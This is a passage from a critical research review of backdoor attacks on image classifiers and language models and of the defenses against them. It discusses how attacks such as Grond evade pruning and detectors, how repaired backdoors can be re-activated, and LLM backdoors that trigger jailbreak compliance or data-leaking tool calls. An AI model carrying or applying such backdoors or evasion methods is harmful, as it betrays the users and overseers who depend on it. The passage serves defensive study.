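| VGG-16 | Same design | 90.10% | 95.14% | 76.51% | 90.58% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 95.31% | 78.42% | 14.53% | 92.68% |
| DenseNet-121 | Same design | 81.07% | 16.91% | 54.76% | 71.29% |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | 95.62% | 23.88% | 48.14% | 88.94% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Same design | 92.61% | 71.17% | 92.13% | 68.72% |
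| EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-18 | 96.23% | 71.07% | 95.41% | 97.67% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | Same design | 96.24% | 90.14% | 97.21% | 97.29% |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | ResNet-18 | 91.83% | 2.17% | 91.67% | 3.82% |

In seven of the 24 repairs, the success rate fell below 60 percent. Some of these failures occur only when the trigger comes from a different design, which a supplier could avoid because they know which network they are training. But on DenseNet-121, FT-SAM cut the success rate to 16.91 percent even with a trigger from the same design, and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.28 points. Grond therefore evades FT-SAM on ResNet-18 but not on every convolutional network.

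None of these repair results includes a range over repeated runs. On ResNet-18, most of Grond's success rates after repair are so far above 60 percent that ordinary variation would probably not change the conclusion, but it could easily change how the defenses rank. For example, RNP left success rates of 85.22, 94.87 and 84.63 percent at the three poisoning rates, with no clear trend.

A version of Grond that changes the labels of poisoned images gave even less regular results. After CLP, its success rate was 100 percent with 5 percent of the data poisoned, 40.83 percent with 1 percent, and 97.03 percent with 0.5 percent. After FT-SAM, the success rates at those poisoning rates were 0, 46.97 and 99.04 percent. The poisoning rate may explain part of this, but it is hard to see why CLP would work only at 1 percent. One network per setting would not be enough to separate the effect of the poisoning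 rate from chance.

The defenders also had little opportunity to adapt, because Xu and Koffas mostly ran the defenses with their default settings. The attacker had trained against the same threshold that CLP uses by default on CIFAR-10. A defender could have chosen a stricter one, especially since CLP had reduced accuracy so little. The one clear exception was FT-SAM on ImageNet200, whose training they shortened because the default settings cut clean accuracy to 46.5 percent. The shorter training preserved accuracy but may also have left more of the backdoor in place.

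A stricter threshold might not be enough, since even pruning with knowledge of the trigger lowered Grond's clean accuracy. Xu and Koffas also added noise to the scales and shifts in the network's batch normalization. At the highest noise level, clean accuracy fell from 94.16 to 84.30 percent in the backdoored network and from 94.76 to 82.43 percent in a clean one. The trigger still worked 99.74 percent of the time. But they didn't prune or retrain the network after adding the noise, so the test doesn't show whether a repair designed specifically for Grond would work.

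### Triggers in regions with few clean images

Grond evaded CLP on ResNet-18, but its attacker had to control training. The attacker in *DSA* (Wang, Li and Wong, 2026) can only poison data and change its labels. This attack reduces the overlap between triggered and clean images, rather than a property of the weights. For each image, it computes a different faint trigger that places the triggered image where clean images are rare.

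Their argument starts from an idealized classifier that learns the poisoned data perfectly. For any kind of image, it predicts the target class with a probability equal to the share of such images in the training data that carry the target label. Suppose 1 percent of the training images are poisoned, and none of the clean images of a certain kind belong to the target class. If this kind is equally common among clean and poisoned images, the probability of the target class is only 1 percent. If it is 1,000 times as common among poisoned images, the probability is

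(0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) ≈ 0.91

The trigger works in the second case because few clean images resemble triggered ones inside the network. Wang and colleagues argue that this also protects the backdoor from fine-tuning, since a defender's clean images include few that could correct the network's response to triggered ones. A visually faint trigger may lack this protection, because the triggered image can still resemble many clean images inside the network.

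The attack was tested against two pruning methods on CIFAR-10. RNP pruned no neurons, or almost none, at every threshold, and attack success stayed at 100 percent. At a threshold of 0.3, RNP neutralized all the other attacks in the comparison. With Fine-Pruning, the backdoor kept working until nearly all 512 filters had been removed, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. Both tests varied the amount of pruning, so the results can't come from one badly chosen setting. This is an advantage over the tests of Grond.

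Wang and colleagues describe this as complete immunity to neuron pruning, which is too strong a claim for results from two methods on one dataset. They did not test ANP or CLP. They also conclude from the Fine-Pruning result that the backdoor is spread across the whole network. But Fine-Pruning removes the least active neurons first, so a single backdoor neuron that is very active on clean images would produce the same result.

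RNP may have failed for a simpler reason. RNP damages the network's ability to classify clean images, then turns down the channels that push those images toward the target class. If triggered images have little in common with clean ones, the backdoor may not affect clean images even in the damaged network, and RNP would have nothing to turn down. Wang and colleagues also report 95 percent clean accuracy after RNP, which is puzzling because their tables list about 91 percent for the unrepaired networks, and removing almost no neurons shouldn't raise accuracy by 4 points.

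Feature shift tuning had more effect than pruning, but it didn't remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it left attack success rates of 87.80 percent at a 5 percent poisoning rate and 60.18 percent at 0.5 percent, with standard deviations of 3.71 and 5.98 points over 50 random seeds. Clean accuracy at the 5 percent poisoning rate fell from 91.27 to 87.97 percent. The undefended results have no standard deviations, so the seeds may have varied only the repair, not the training of the backdoored network.

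According to the paper's abstract, the attack leads its strongest competitor by 50 to 85 percentage points under fine-tuning defenses. In the results for feature shift tuning, the lead ranges from about 30 points on TinyImageNet to nearly 100 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. With other forms of fine-tuning, the lead could disappear. On GTSRB at a 5 percent poisoning rate, the older SSBA attack still worked 90.09 percent of the time after FE-tuning, compared with 74.81 percent for the density-aware attack. The paper describes FE-tuning inconsistently, as training only the layers that extract features in the main text and only the final layer in the appendix.

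Comparisons between attacks also depend on how well the defense worked in the lab that tested it. After feature shift tuning on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues measured a 2.13 percent success rate for Blend, whereas Xu and Koffas measured 100 percent. Both used ResNet-18 and poisoned 5 percent of the data. Wang and colleagues gave the defender twice as many clean images, and the trigger images may have differed, but such a large disagreement makes it hard to say how strong this defense is.

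The attacker doesn't control training but needs a good clean classifier of their own to compute the triggers. When Wang and colleagues replaced this classifier with progressively simpler ones, the attack's success rate without a defense stayed above 99 percent. After FE-tuning, the success rate was 78.68 percent with the strongest of these classifiers and 12.87 percent with the weakest.

Placing triggered images where clean ones are rare could also make them easier to find. Qi and colleagues tried to make triggered and clean images overlap inside the network, whereas this attack avoids overlap, so a defender who could measure how unusual an image is compared with clean data might have an advantage. Wang and colleagues tested detectors including Neural Cleanse and STRIP, and both missed the attack. SampDetox, which tries to remove triggers from the data instead of repairing the network, cut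 the attack's success rate to 16.97 percent, with clean accuracy at 90.27 percent.

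## What a failed defense and a successful repair each prove

Grond's backdoor survived all nine repair methods in its main test on CIFAR-10. This shows that those methods missed the backdoor, but another method could still find it. In other tests, a repair brought the attack success rate close to zero, which shows that one trigger no longer works, though the backdoor may still be in the network.

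### Grond's measured footprints

Tajalli and colleagues measured Grond and nine other attacks with the same metrics. The table shows Grond's UCLC, the weight-based estimate of channel sensitivity that the attacker keeps low, and how often the backdoor worked. The higher poisoning rate was 5 percent on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, 0.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 percent on Tiny ImageNet. The lower rate was 0.3 percent on all four datasets.

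| Dataset | UCLC, clean network | UCLC, Grond (higher / lower rate) | Attack success (higher / lower rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.09 | 3.60 / 3.18 | 92.9% / 76.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.92 | 3.78 / 4.10 | 58.7% / 43.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4.19 | 4.33 / 4.33 | 76.3% / 74.3% |
| Imagenette | 5.31 | 3.14 / 3.73 | 60.2% / 1.8% |

Grond's values are lower than the clean network's on three datasets. On Tiny ImageNet they are slightly higher, but by much less than the usual variation between training runs.

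Of the ten attacks, Grond had the smallest footprint in the parameters, averaging 0.19 over all datasets and metrics on a scale from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). Its footprint averaged 0.33 in the representations and 0.42 in the input, where four other attacks had smaller footprints. Every other attack scored above 0.42 in at least one of the three places, so Grond is the most balanced attack in the study, but its footprint isn't small everywhere.

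How visible the backdoor is in the network's representations depends on the poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent of the data poisoned, Grond's silhouette score was 0.435, not far below Blend's 0.473, so the poisoned images formed a fairly distinct cluster. Another measure, for which higher values mean more overlap between poisoned and genuine images, rose from 0.87 at 5 percent to 5.81 at 0.3 percent. Xu and Koffas suggest that this overlap is a by-product of a faint trigger and inconspicuous weights. Their plots show the overlap at a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, but the measurements at 5 percent suggest that it doesn't occur at every rate.

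Some of Grond's small footprints may reflect weak backdoors. Only five of its eight configurations had a success rate of at least 60 percent, and only one reached 80 percent. The Imagenette network with a success rate of 1.8 percent has a low UCLC, but it has almost no backdoor to detect.

That explanation doesn't work for CIFAR-10 at the 5 percent rate. Tajalli and colleagues trained Grond 14 more times in that configuration, with three different target classes. All 15 backdoors worked at least 80 percent of the time, and their UCLCs ranged from 3.44 to 4.60. The lowest UCLC among 28 networks with other backdoors was 6.04, so Grond reliably lowered the quantity it targets. But its range of trigger-activated change (TAC) overlapped with that of the other attacks, which means its channels still responded to the trigger about as much as those in some other backdoored networks.

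Xiaoyun Xu and Stjepan Picek co-wrote both the measurement study and the paper that introduced Grond, so the study isn't an independent check. It does report results unfavorable to the attack, including the low success rates.

### Could an unusually low value be a signal?

An attacker who suppresses a quantity too much may create a new anomaly. On CIFAR-10, a defender who flagged every ResNet-18 with a UCLC below 5 would have caught all 15 Grond networks and none of the 28 comparison networks.

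Tajalli and colleagues did not test this as a detector. Their comparison networks all had other backdoors, so we can't tell from their figures how often clean networks fall below 5. They report a UCLC of 6.09 for one clean network. If clean networks vary between seeds by about 17 percent, as the backdoored ones typically did, one standard deviation is about 1.0, and the Grond values lie 1.4 to 2.6 standard deviations below the clean network's value. A threshold that caught most Grond networks would then also flag some clean ones.

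The defender would also need to know what UCLC to expect from a clean network. It depends on the architecture, the dataset and probably the training schedule, so the defender would have to train several clean networks in the same way. That would remove the method's main advantage, which is that it needs no data. On VGG-16, Grond's UCLC was well below the clean network's on CIFAR-10 (4.12 compared with 7.75) but slightly above it on CIFAR-100 (4.77 compared with 4.63). A defender looking for low values would have had no warning on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet.

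Another possible signal is a lack of outliers within layers. If norms followed a bell curve, as the earlier estimate assumed, a clean ResNet-18 would have about six outliers, and fewer than one network in 500 would have none, so a network with none would be suspicious. But real norms may not follow a bell curve, and Grond networks may still have some outliers. Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 points, so it must have pruned some channels.

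### Defenses tailored to Grond

The best evidence that Grond is hard to remove comes from tests in which the defender knew something about the attack. In one, described earlier, Xu and Koffas pruned neurons by TAC, and clean accuracy fell.

The result is evidence against the premise that a defender can switch off the backdoor neurons with little loss of accuracy on clean inputs. It doesn't show that the backdoor leaves no trace in the neurons. Grond's trigger resembles features of the target class, so neurons that help recognize that class should respond to the trigger even in a clean network. Ranking neurons by TAC alone mixes these neurons with those that respond only because of the backdoor. Dividing each neuron's TAC by its TAC in a clean network, as Tajalli and colleagues do, might separate the two groups better.

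Xu and Koffas also added noise to the network's batch normalization. The trigger still worked at the highest noise level, as we saw earlier. At lower levels, its success rate never fell below 96.22 percent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.16 percent to between 88.33 and 93.88 percent. They interpret this as support for Grond's stealthiness in the parameters. But the test measures whether a backdoor survives noise, and one that does can still be easy to find. They didn't report the same test for BadNets or any other backdoor, so we can't tell whether Grond is unusually resistant to noise.

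They then tested five detectors on 20 ResNet-18 networks backdoored with Grond at each poisoning rate. Each detector tries to reconstruct a trigger from the network. The table shows how many of the 20 each detector flagged.

| Detector | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tabor | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
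| Unicorn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These detection rates are poor, but 20 networks are too few to measure them precisely. A detector that catches 10 percent of such networks would still miss all 20 about 12 percent of the time. How to interpret Neural Cleanse's five detections also depends on its false-alarm rate. If it flagged one in ten clean networks, it would flag five or more out of 20 clean networks only about 4 percent of the time, so some of its five detections would probably reflect real traces of the backdoor. If it flagged one in four, it would flag five out of 20 clean networks on average, so the five detections would not be evidence that it had found the backdoor.

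A detector this weak can't provide much reassurance. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a downloaded network has a backdoor like Grond's. The detector catches 25 percent of such networks and falsely flags 5 percent of clean ones. If it raises no alarm, the probability of a backdoor is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.08

The user has learned almost nothing, because most backdoored networks would also have passed.

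### Defenses and the footprints they target

A defense that misses a backdoor may be looking in the wrong place. Tajalli and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette by comparing attacks' footprints with the outcomes of ten defenses. An attack that barely worked to begin with will have a low success rate after any repair, whatever its footprint, so they estimated how much of each footprint and each defense outcome they could predict from the dataset and the original success rate. They then subtracted that part and compared the rankings of what was left.

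Attacks with a small footprint tended to evade defenses that targeted that kind of footprint. We have already seen this for the parameter metrics and the outcomes of pruning and repair methods. Likewise, input metrics were most closely associated with the outcomes of defenses that reconstruct triggers, and representation metrics with the outcomes of detectors that look for poisoned images.

These are correlations across ten attacks that differ in many other ways, so they don't prove that a small footprint caused the evasion. But they fit the earlier ResNet-18 experiment, in which CLP almost eliminated Grond's backdoor when Xu and Koffas left out the component that limits channel sensitivity.

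Even when repairs fail to remove a backdoor, a search of the training data can find the poisoned images. Xu and Koffas searched Grond's training data with CT, the detector that relies on random labels. At a 5 percent poisoning rate, at which Grond evaded all nine repairs, CT found all but one of the poisoned images.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images found | Clean images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
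| 5% | 2,499 of 2,500 | 671 of 47,500 |
| 2.5% | 115 of 1,250 | 7,220 of 48,750 |
| 1% | 208 of 500 | 6,690 of 49,500 |
| 0.5% | 90 of 250 | 6,738 of 49,750 |
| 0.3% | 29 of 150 | 6,349 of 49,850 |

The attack thus left an obvious trace in the training data at the highest rate, even though no repair of the network succeeded. At 2.5 percent, CT flagged 9 percent of the poisoned images and 15 percent of the clean ones, worse than choosing at random. Xu and Koffas explain that the random labels erase the ordinary class features the network has learned, and with them its response to a trigger that resembles those features. This explains the failures but not the near-perfect result at 5 percent. Perhaps the network learns the trigger as a separate feature when half of the target class carries it.

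Grond's attacker supplies the finished network and can keep the training data, so a user who downloads the network couldn't run CT.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Even if many defenses fail, someone might still invent one that works. Cryptography offers a way to rule this out for certain networks. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient algorithm can detect, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as experts believe. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) summarize these results and claim to extend them to modern image classifiers.

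The original work contains two kinds of guarantee. Black-box undetectability means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored network from a clean one by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. This guarantee does not limit inspection defenses, because the construction relies on extra components that are easy to find in the weights. White-box undetectability means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two networks apart even with access to every weight and the training data. That would defeat every efficient detector based on neurons or weights, including future ones.

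Goldwasser and colleagues proved the white-box guarantee only for simple models. One is a two-class classifier with a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whose weights are drawn at random instead of trained. They showed that an efficient test for the backdoor would also efficiently solve a problem called sparse principal component analysis, which they assumed is hard. The problem is to decide whether a large set of random-looking vectors varies slightly more in some hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

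Nobody has proved that the problem is hard, but its difficulty follows from another conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden group of mutually connected points in a large random graph. Cryptography often relies on such assumptions, and a proof that depends on one is still much stronger evidence than a list of failed defenses.

The theorem has limits that matter for its interpretation:

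- It concerns efficient algorithms. The weights of clean and backdoored networks follow different distributions, so a statistical footprint exists, but finding it may take an impractical amount of computation.
- The guarantee is weaker than cryptographers usually require. A test that flags 51 percent of backdoored networks and 50 percent of clean ones has an advantage of one percentage point. The theorem states that this advantage approaches zero as the network grows, but not as quickly as the usual cryptographic standard demands.
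- Undetectable doesn't mean irremovable. A defender who can't tell whether a network has a backdoor can still try to repair it.

Eggen and colleagues aim to extend this work from these simple models to trained networks. They tested two image classifiers with different architectures, ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer, on ordinary photographs and medical images. Their attacker supplies the network and can modify its weights. They argue that detecting the backdoor amounts to deciding which of two unknown distributions the weights came from, which they conjecture is intractable in practice.

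That is a conjecture. The proof for random weights doesn't carry over directly, because training makes the weights depend on one another and nobody has an exact description of the distribution of clean trained networks. Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to defenders who have no clean version of the network, because anyone with both versions could immediately see that the output-layer weights differ. They also criticize an earlier preprint by Choudhary and colleagues that claims a proof for trained networks. The clean reference in that proof is a version of the network with added noise instead of the original.

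The experimental support comes from tests of five defenses: Fine-Pruning, weight clipping, adding noise to the weights, and two methods that reconstruct triggers, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv. Eggen and colleagues report that none neutralized the backdoor without making the network unusable. This is the same kind of evidence as for Grond, with the same weakness. The tests don't include CLP or adversarial neuron pruning. Testing CLP would be uninformative anyway, because it examines only convolutional layers, which this attack doesn't change.

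Eggen and colleagues also argue that every trained classifier contains internal directions that an attacker can exploit, because it must separate its classes somehow. If so, an attacker may need to add little or no new structure to create a backdoor. But that would also make a backdoor harder to distinguish from the ordinary vulnerability of neural networks to small, carefully computed changes. It again helps to compare how often the same trigger works before and after the attacker modifies the network.

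### What can remain after a successful repair

A repair can also lower the attack success rate without removing the neurons that detect the trigger. In the earlier example, neuron C had an activation of 4.20 on triggered images, and a neuron in the next layer passed on only the part above 3, which was 1.20. If a repair raises that threshold to 4.5, the second neuron outputs zero and the attack success rate falls to zero. But C still detects the trigger, and a slightly different trigger that raised its activation to 5.70 would restore the output of 1.20.

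Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for this kind of leftover response. They used TAC to select the backdoor neurons in each layer of the original backdoored network. They then compared how these neurons responded to triggered images before and after the repair, using a similarity score that equals 1 when the patterns of activation are the same. If R is the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored one, and C is the similarity of a clean network to the backdoored one, each layer's value is

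(R − C) / (1 − C)

The average over all layers is the backdoor existence coefficient. It is 1 for the unrepaired network and 0 for the clean one. For example, if R is 0.86 and C is 0.30, the value is 0.56/0.70 = 0.8.

In a comparison of three attacks and three defenses, the coefficient stayed high after repairs that had reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoors lie dormant. The coefficient alone is weak evidence for this, because a repaired network started from the backdoored network's weights, while the clean network was trained separately. We would expect the repaired network to resemble the backdoored network more closely than the clean network does in almost any group of neurons, even those irrelevant to the backdoor. Computing the coefficient for randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the similarity is specific to the backdoor.

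Their stronger evidence is that small changes to the original trigger can make the attack work again without any change to the repaired network. They considered attackers who can read the repaired network's weights, attackers who can only send it images and see its scores, and attackers who prepare the new trigger on networks they have repaired themselves. The last case fits a supplier, who has the backdoored original and can run public defenses on it. Their experiments covered nine attacks, eight defenses, four datasets and three architectures, and they report that re-activation was effective.

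### Relearning a backdoor

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues tested how quickly a repaired network relearns its old backdoor. They briefly retrained the networks on a small dataset that included a few triggered images with the attacker's label, fewer than 1 percent of the number used to plant the backdoor. The experiments covered four data-poisoning attacks, including BadNets and Blend, and five repair methods.

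All five repairs had achieved very low attack success rates, but all five networks quickly regained the backdoor when retrained. The success rate rose to about 82 percent on average after adversarial neuron pruning and about 85 percent after feature shift tuning. Clean networks given the same retraining kept low success rates. This control is needed because enough poisoned data would teach the backdoor to any network.

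The results also stayed low after exact purification, Min and colleagues' term for fine-tuning the network on correctly labeled images that carry the real trigger. A real defender could not do this without the trigger, but the result shows that a repair can resist relearning.

Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs leave traces of the backdoor. That is the most likely explanation, but repaired networks also differ from clean ones in other ways, and pruning or fine-tuning might make them quicker to learn any new trigger. Retraining a repaired network on an unfamiliar trigger would test this. If it learned the old trigger much faster than the new one, we could attribute the difference to what remained of the original backdoor. Exact purification doesn't settle the question, because it trains the network to ignore the trigger, which goes beyond removing what the network had learned.

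To find out why exact purification held up better, they studied networks on a straight line between the backdoored and repaired weights:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W(backdoored) + t · W(repaired)

The network is the backdoored one at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. At t = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its two values. Ordinary repairs left the network so close to the region where the backdoor works that a little retraining could restore the backdoor. Exact purification moved the network further from that region.

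Their own defense, path-aware minimization, tries to do this without the real trigger. The defender first reconstructs a likely trigger, then takes a network partway along the line and calculates which weight changes would help it correctly label images carrying the reconstructed trigger. The defender applies those changes to the repaired network and repeats the process. Min and colleagues report that attack success stayed low after retraining in a range of settings. The method depends on a good reconstruction, which may be hard to get for an attack like Grond, since detectors that reconstruct triggers rarely flagged it.

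Relearning requires someone to change the repaired network's weights, which could happen if its owner later fine-tunes it on data the attacker has poisoned. Min and colleagues therefore also searched for small changes to individual images that would have the same effect as the retraining. Their first version also fooled clean networks, and they suspect it had found ordinary adversarial changes instead of the backdoor. They then revised the search to avoid changes that work without a backdoor. They describe the resulting attack as using only queries to the repaired network, but preparing it also uses a retrained copy, which an outsider would have to obtain first.

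The failure of the first version is a warning for all re-activation experiments, including those by Zhu and colleagues. A modified trigger, like an original one, is evidence of a surviving backdoor only if it works much better on the repaired network than on a clean one.

### What published tests usually cover

Most published defenses have not faced tests this demanding. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 defense papers and found that the most used attacks were BadNets and Blend, both from 2017. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. Papers typically tested one to five attacks on three datasets and one to three types of network. Only nine papers reported any measure of how stealthy the attacks were.

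About 58 percent of the papers in the review considered an adaptive attacker (67 percent at security conferences and 55 percent at AI conferences). These figures are hard to reconcile with the review's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know them. Considering an adaptive attacker may mean anything from a brief experiment to a serious attempt to break the defense, so the count doesn't measure how demanding the tests were.

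About 65 percent of papers at AI conferences and 80 percent at security conferences reported attack success rates, but only 48 and 39 percent, respectively, reported clean accuracy. Without clean accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a defense repaired the network or ruined it. Most papers also did not discuss how their defense affects a network without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defenses, five attacks and four architectures. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift combined a low attack success rate (at most about 1 percent) with reasonable clean accuracy (roughly 66 to 80 percent). It works before training, so it can't help someone who receives a finished network. The other defenses either left the backdoor active or destroyed the network's accuracy. Neural attention distillation had left an average attack success rate of 4.30 percent in the original CIFAR-10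 tests of CLP. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, it left about 25 percent on CIFAR-100 and severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

Older attacks such as BadNets were sometimes hard to stop too. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still succeeded 93.8 percent of the time against a defense that separates incompatible groups of training data. A defense that stops a sophisticated attack can therefore still fail on a simple one, and Abad and colleagues recommend testing defenses against both.

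The review, which shares several authors with the Grond paper, describes Grond as stealthy in the input, the representations and the parameters. Later measurements by Tajalli and colleagues clearly support that description only for the parameters. The review's experiments did not include Grond, Adap-Patch or Adap-Blend, so they show how defenses perform on larger datasets and different architectures, but not how they perform against these attacks.

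## Transformers and language models

Channel Lipschitzness based pruning (CLP) examines only convolutional layers. Language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which have few or no convolutional layers. A defender can still read a transformer's weights and record its activations, but needs a different measure of what looks abnormal.

### What takes the place of a channel

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A vision transformer does the same with small squares of an image. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, attention heads pass information between tokens, and each head computes from the input how much each token receives from the others. Then a feed-forward block processes each token separately, using neurons much like those in an image classifier.

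Tajalli and colleagues trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 but reported neither UCLC nor trigger-activated change (TAC) for it, because both metrics are designed for convolutional channels. They did measure how well triggered and clean images separate in its representations, and ranked eight attacks by this separation. The transformer's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.35 with ResNet-18's, compared with 0.73 for VGG-16's. This may be partly because some attacks, such as WaNet and BppAttack, worked much less often on the transformer.

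TAC is fairly easy to adapt to transformers, because a researcher can record a feed-forward neuron's activation with and without the trigger. But adding a trigger phrase makes the text longer, so the researcher must choose which tokens to compare.

UCLC is harder to adapt because it multiplies the spectral norms of fixed matrices. An attention head mixes tokens in proportions that depend on the input, so it has no fixed matrix for this step. If a unit multiplies its input x by itself, raising x from 1 to 1.1 changes the output by 0.21, but raising it from 100 to 100.1 changes the output by about 20, so no single number describes the unit's sensitivity unless we limit the size of x.

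The argument for measuring sensitivity is also weaker for text. The argument is that a channel must be very sensitive to react strongly to a faint trigger, but replacing one token with another always changes the input by at least some minimum amount.

A replacement for UCLC would have to define:

- the unit, which could be a head, a feed-forward neuron, or a direction in the activations that many neurons share
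- the size of a change to a text
- the tokens at which to measure the response
- the normal range, based on other units in the layer or on clean models

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studies attention heads by swapping a head's activations between two runs of a model and measuring the effect on the output. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the same heads helped determine the output language whether it was French, German, Italian or Spanish. If a backdoor that switches languages uses these heads, removing them would also damage the model's normal ability to produce the right language.

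### Phrases, contexts and open-ended payloads

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoored language model. The model names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the question starts with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead.

The trigger can take forms other than one fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by several short strings spread over a conversation, and others triggered by fine-tuning the model. The payload, the behavior the trigger switches on, can also be an action, such as the tool call that sends out private data in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026).

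A defender of a language model has no short list of target classes to test. Neural Cleanse runs ten searches on a CIFAR-10 classifier, one per class, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token replies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *ConfGuard* that most existing defenses are ineffective for language models because they were designed for classification. A defender has to guess what kind of payload the attacker chose, or look for traces that don't depend on the payload.

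### Weakening critical neurons

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, assume a particular payload. Their method, DeCNIP, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. It needs the model's weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 ordinary ones, and has five steps:

1. Search for a three-token string that makes the model respond to harmful requests as it does to ordinary ones. The search repeatedly swaps tokens, using gradients to choose promising replacements.
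2. Keep the strings that make the model comply often enough.
3. Record the average activations in each feed-forward block on ordinary requests, on harmful requests, and on harmful requests with the strings added. The normal level is the average of the first two.
4. Flag a neuron if the strings raise a positive activation by more than a set amount and a set percentage. In two of the block's three weight matrices, also flag it if its activation changes sign and moves by more than the set amount.
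5. Multiply the flagged neurons' weights by 0.1.

For Llama-2-7B, the limits in step 4 were an absolute increase of 1 and a relative increase of 25 percent. DeCNIP flags a neuron that goes from 4.0 to 5.5, because the increase of 1.5, or 37.5 percent, exceeds both limits. It does not flag one that goes from 10.0 to 11.5, because that increase is only 15 percent.

The comparison in step 4 resembles TAC, with a reconstructed trigger in place of the real one. But it counts only increases and changes of sign. It would not flag a neuron whose activation drops from 4.0 to 0.5, so it could miss a backdoor that works by suppressing neurons.

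Li, Han and colleagues tested four attacks on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. BadEdit and JailbreakEdit edit the weights directly, while VPI and SleeperAgent use training. The attack success rate is the share of 712 harmful requests for which the model gave an unsafe answer that followed the instruction. The table shows averages over the four attacks, recalculated from the individual results because some of the published averages don't match them. The last column gives the share of HumanEval programming problems solved.

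| Model | Attack success before repair | After repair, reconstructed triggers | After repair, original triggers | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 9.39% | 10.45% | 11.28% → 10.74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 0.48% | 0.18% | 48.99% → 47.58% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.00% | 4.43% | 0.28% | 45.92% → 43.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 0.39% | 1.46% | 74.76% → 73.36% |
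| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 2.08% | 0.24% | 80.80% → 79.16% |

The published average for the reconstructed triggers is 2.90 percent, but the individual results average 3.35 percent. On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP lowered the average success rate from 56.53 to 7.33 percent. Conversation quality scores on the five smaller models fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points out of ten.

None of the seven competing defenses did as well across all five models. Fine-tuning on safety data cut the success rate to about 3 percent or less on Gemma and both Qwen models, but left it above 50 percent on both Llama models. It also nearly destroyed Qwen2.5's programming ability.

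DeCNIP works only if the defender weakens the flagged neurons instead of removing them, despite the word "pruning" in its name. The next table shows how changing the multiplier in step 5 affected two models with the VPI backdoor.

| Multiplier | Llama-3.1: attack success | Llama-3.1: problems solved | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 86.53% | 48.90% | 78.47% | 80.98% |
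| 0.25 | 1.81% | 48.52% | 41.67% | 79.51% |
| 0.1 | 0.97% | 47.92% | 4.72% | 79.34% |
| 0.01 | 0.27% | 4.51% | 2.36% | 1.34% |
| 0 (removal) | 0.14% | 0.49% | 0.42% | 0.85% |

DeCNIP flags only about 0.1 percent of the neurons, but removing them almost eliminates the model's ability to program, so they are not specific to the backdoor. Reducing their weights to a tenth lowers Qwen3's score by less than 2 points, while reducing them to a hundredth lowers it by 78. Li, Han and colleagues attribute the collapse to excessive pruning, which doesn't explain why it is so abrupt. Their list of settings gives the multiplier as 0.01, but the main results match 0.1, so a user who copied the listed value could ruin the model.

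In step 2, the researchers kept strings that worked at least 90 percent as often as the original trigger, a threshold that a real defender couldn't compute.

Most of the reconstructed triggers are gibberish unrelated to the originals. The search is based on a technique for finding strings that make ordinary, safety-trained models comply with harmful requests, so it might find similar strings in a clean model. Li, Han and colleagues don't report a test on clean models, or how often the backdoored models comply without any trigger. The repair may therefore work partly by strengthening refusals in general. That would still help against this payload, but not against a backdoor that leaks data or inserts bugs into code.

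They also didn't test an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker would presumably try to keep the activation differences in step 4 small, but we don't know whether the backdoor would still work.

### Reading the weights of language models

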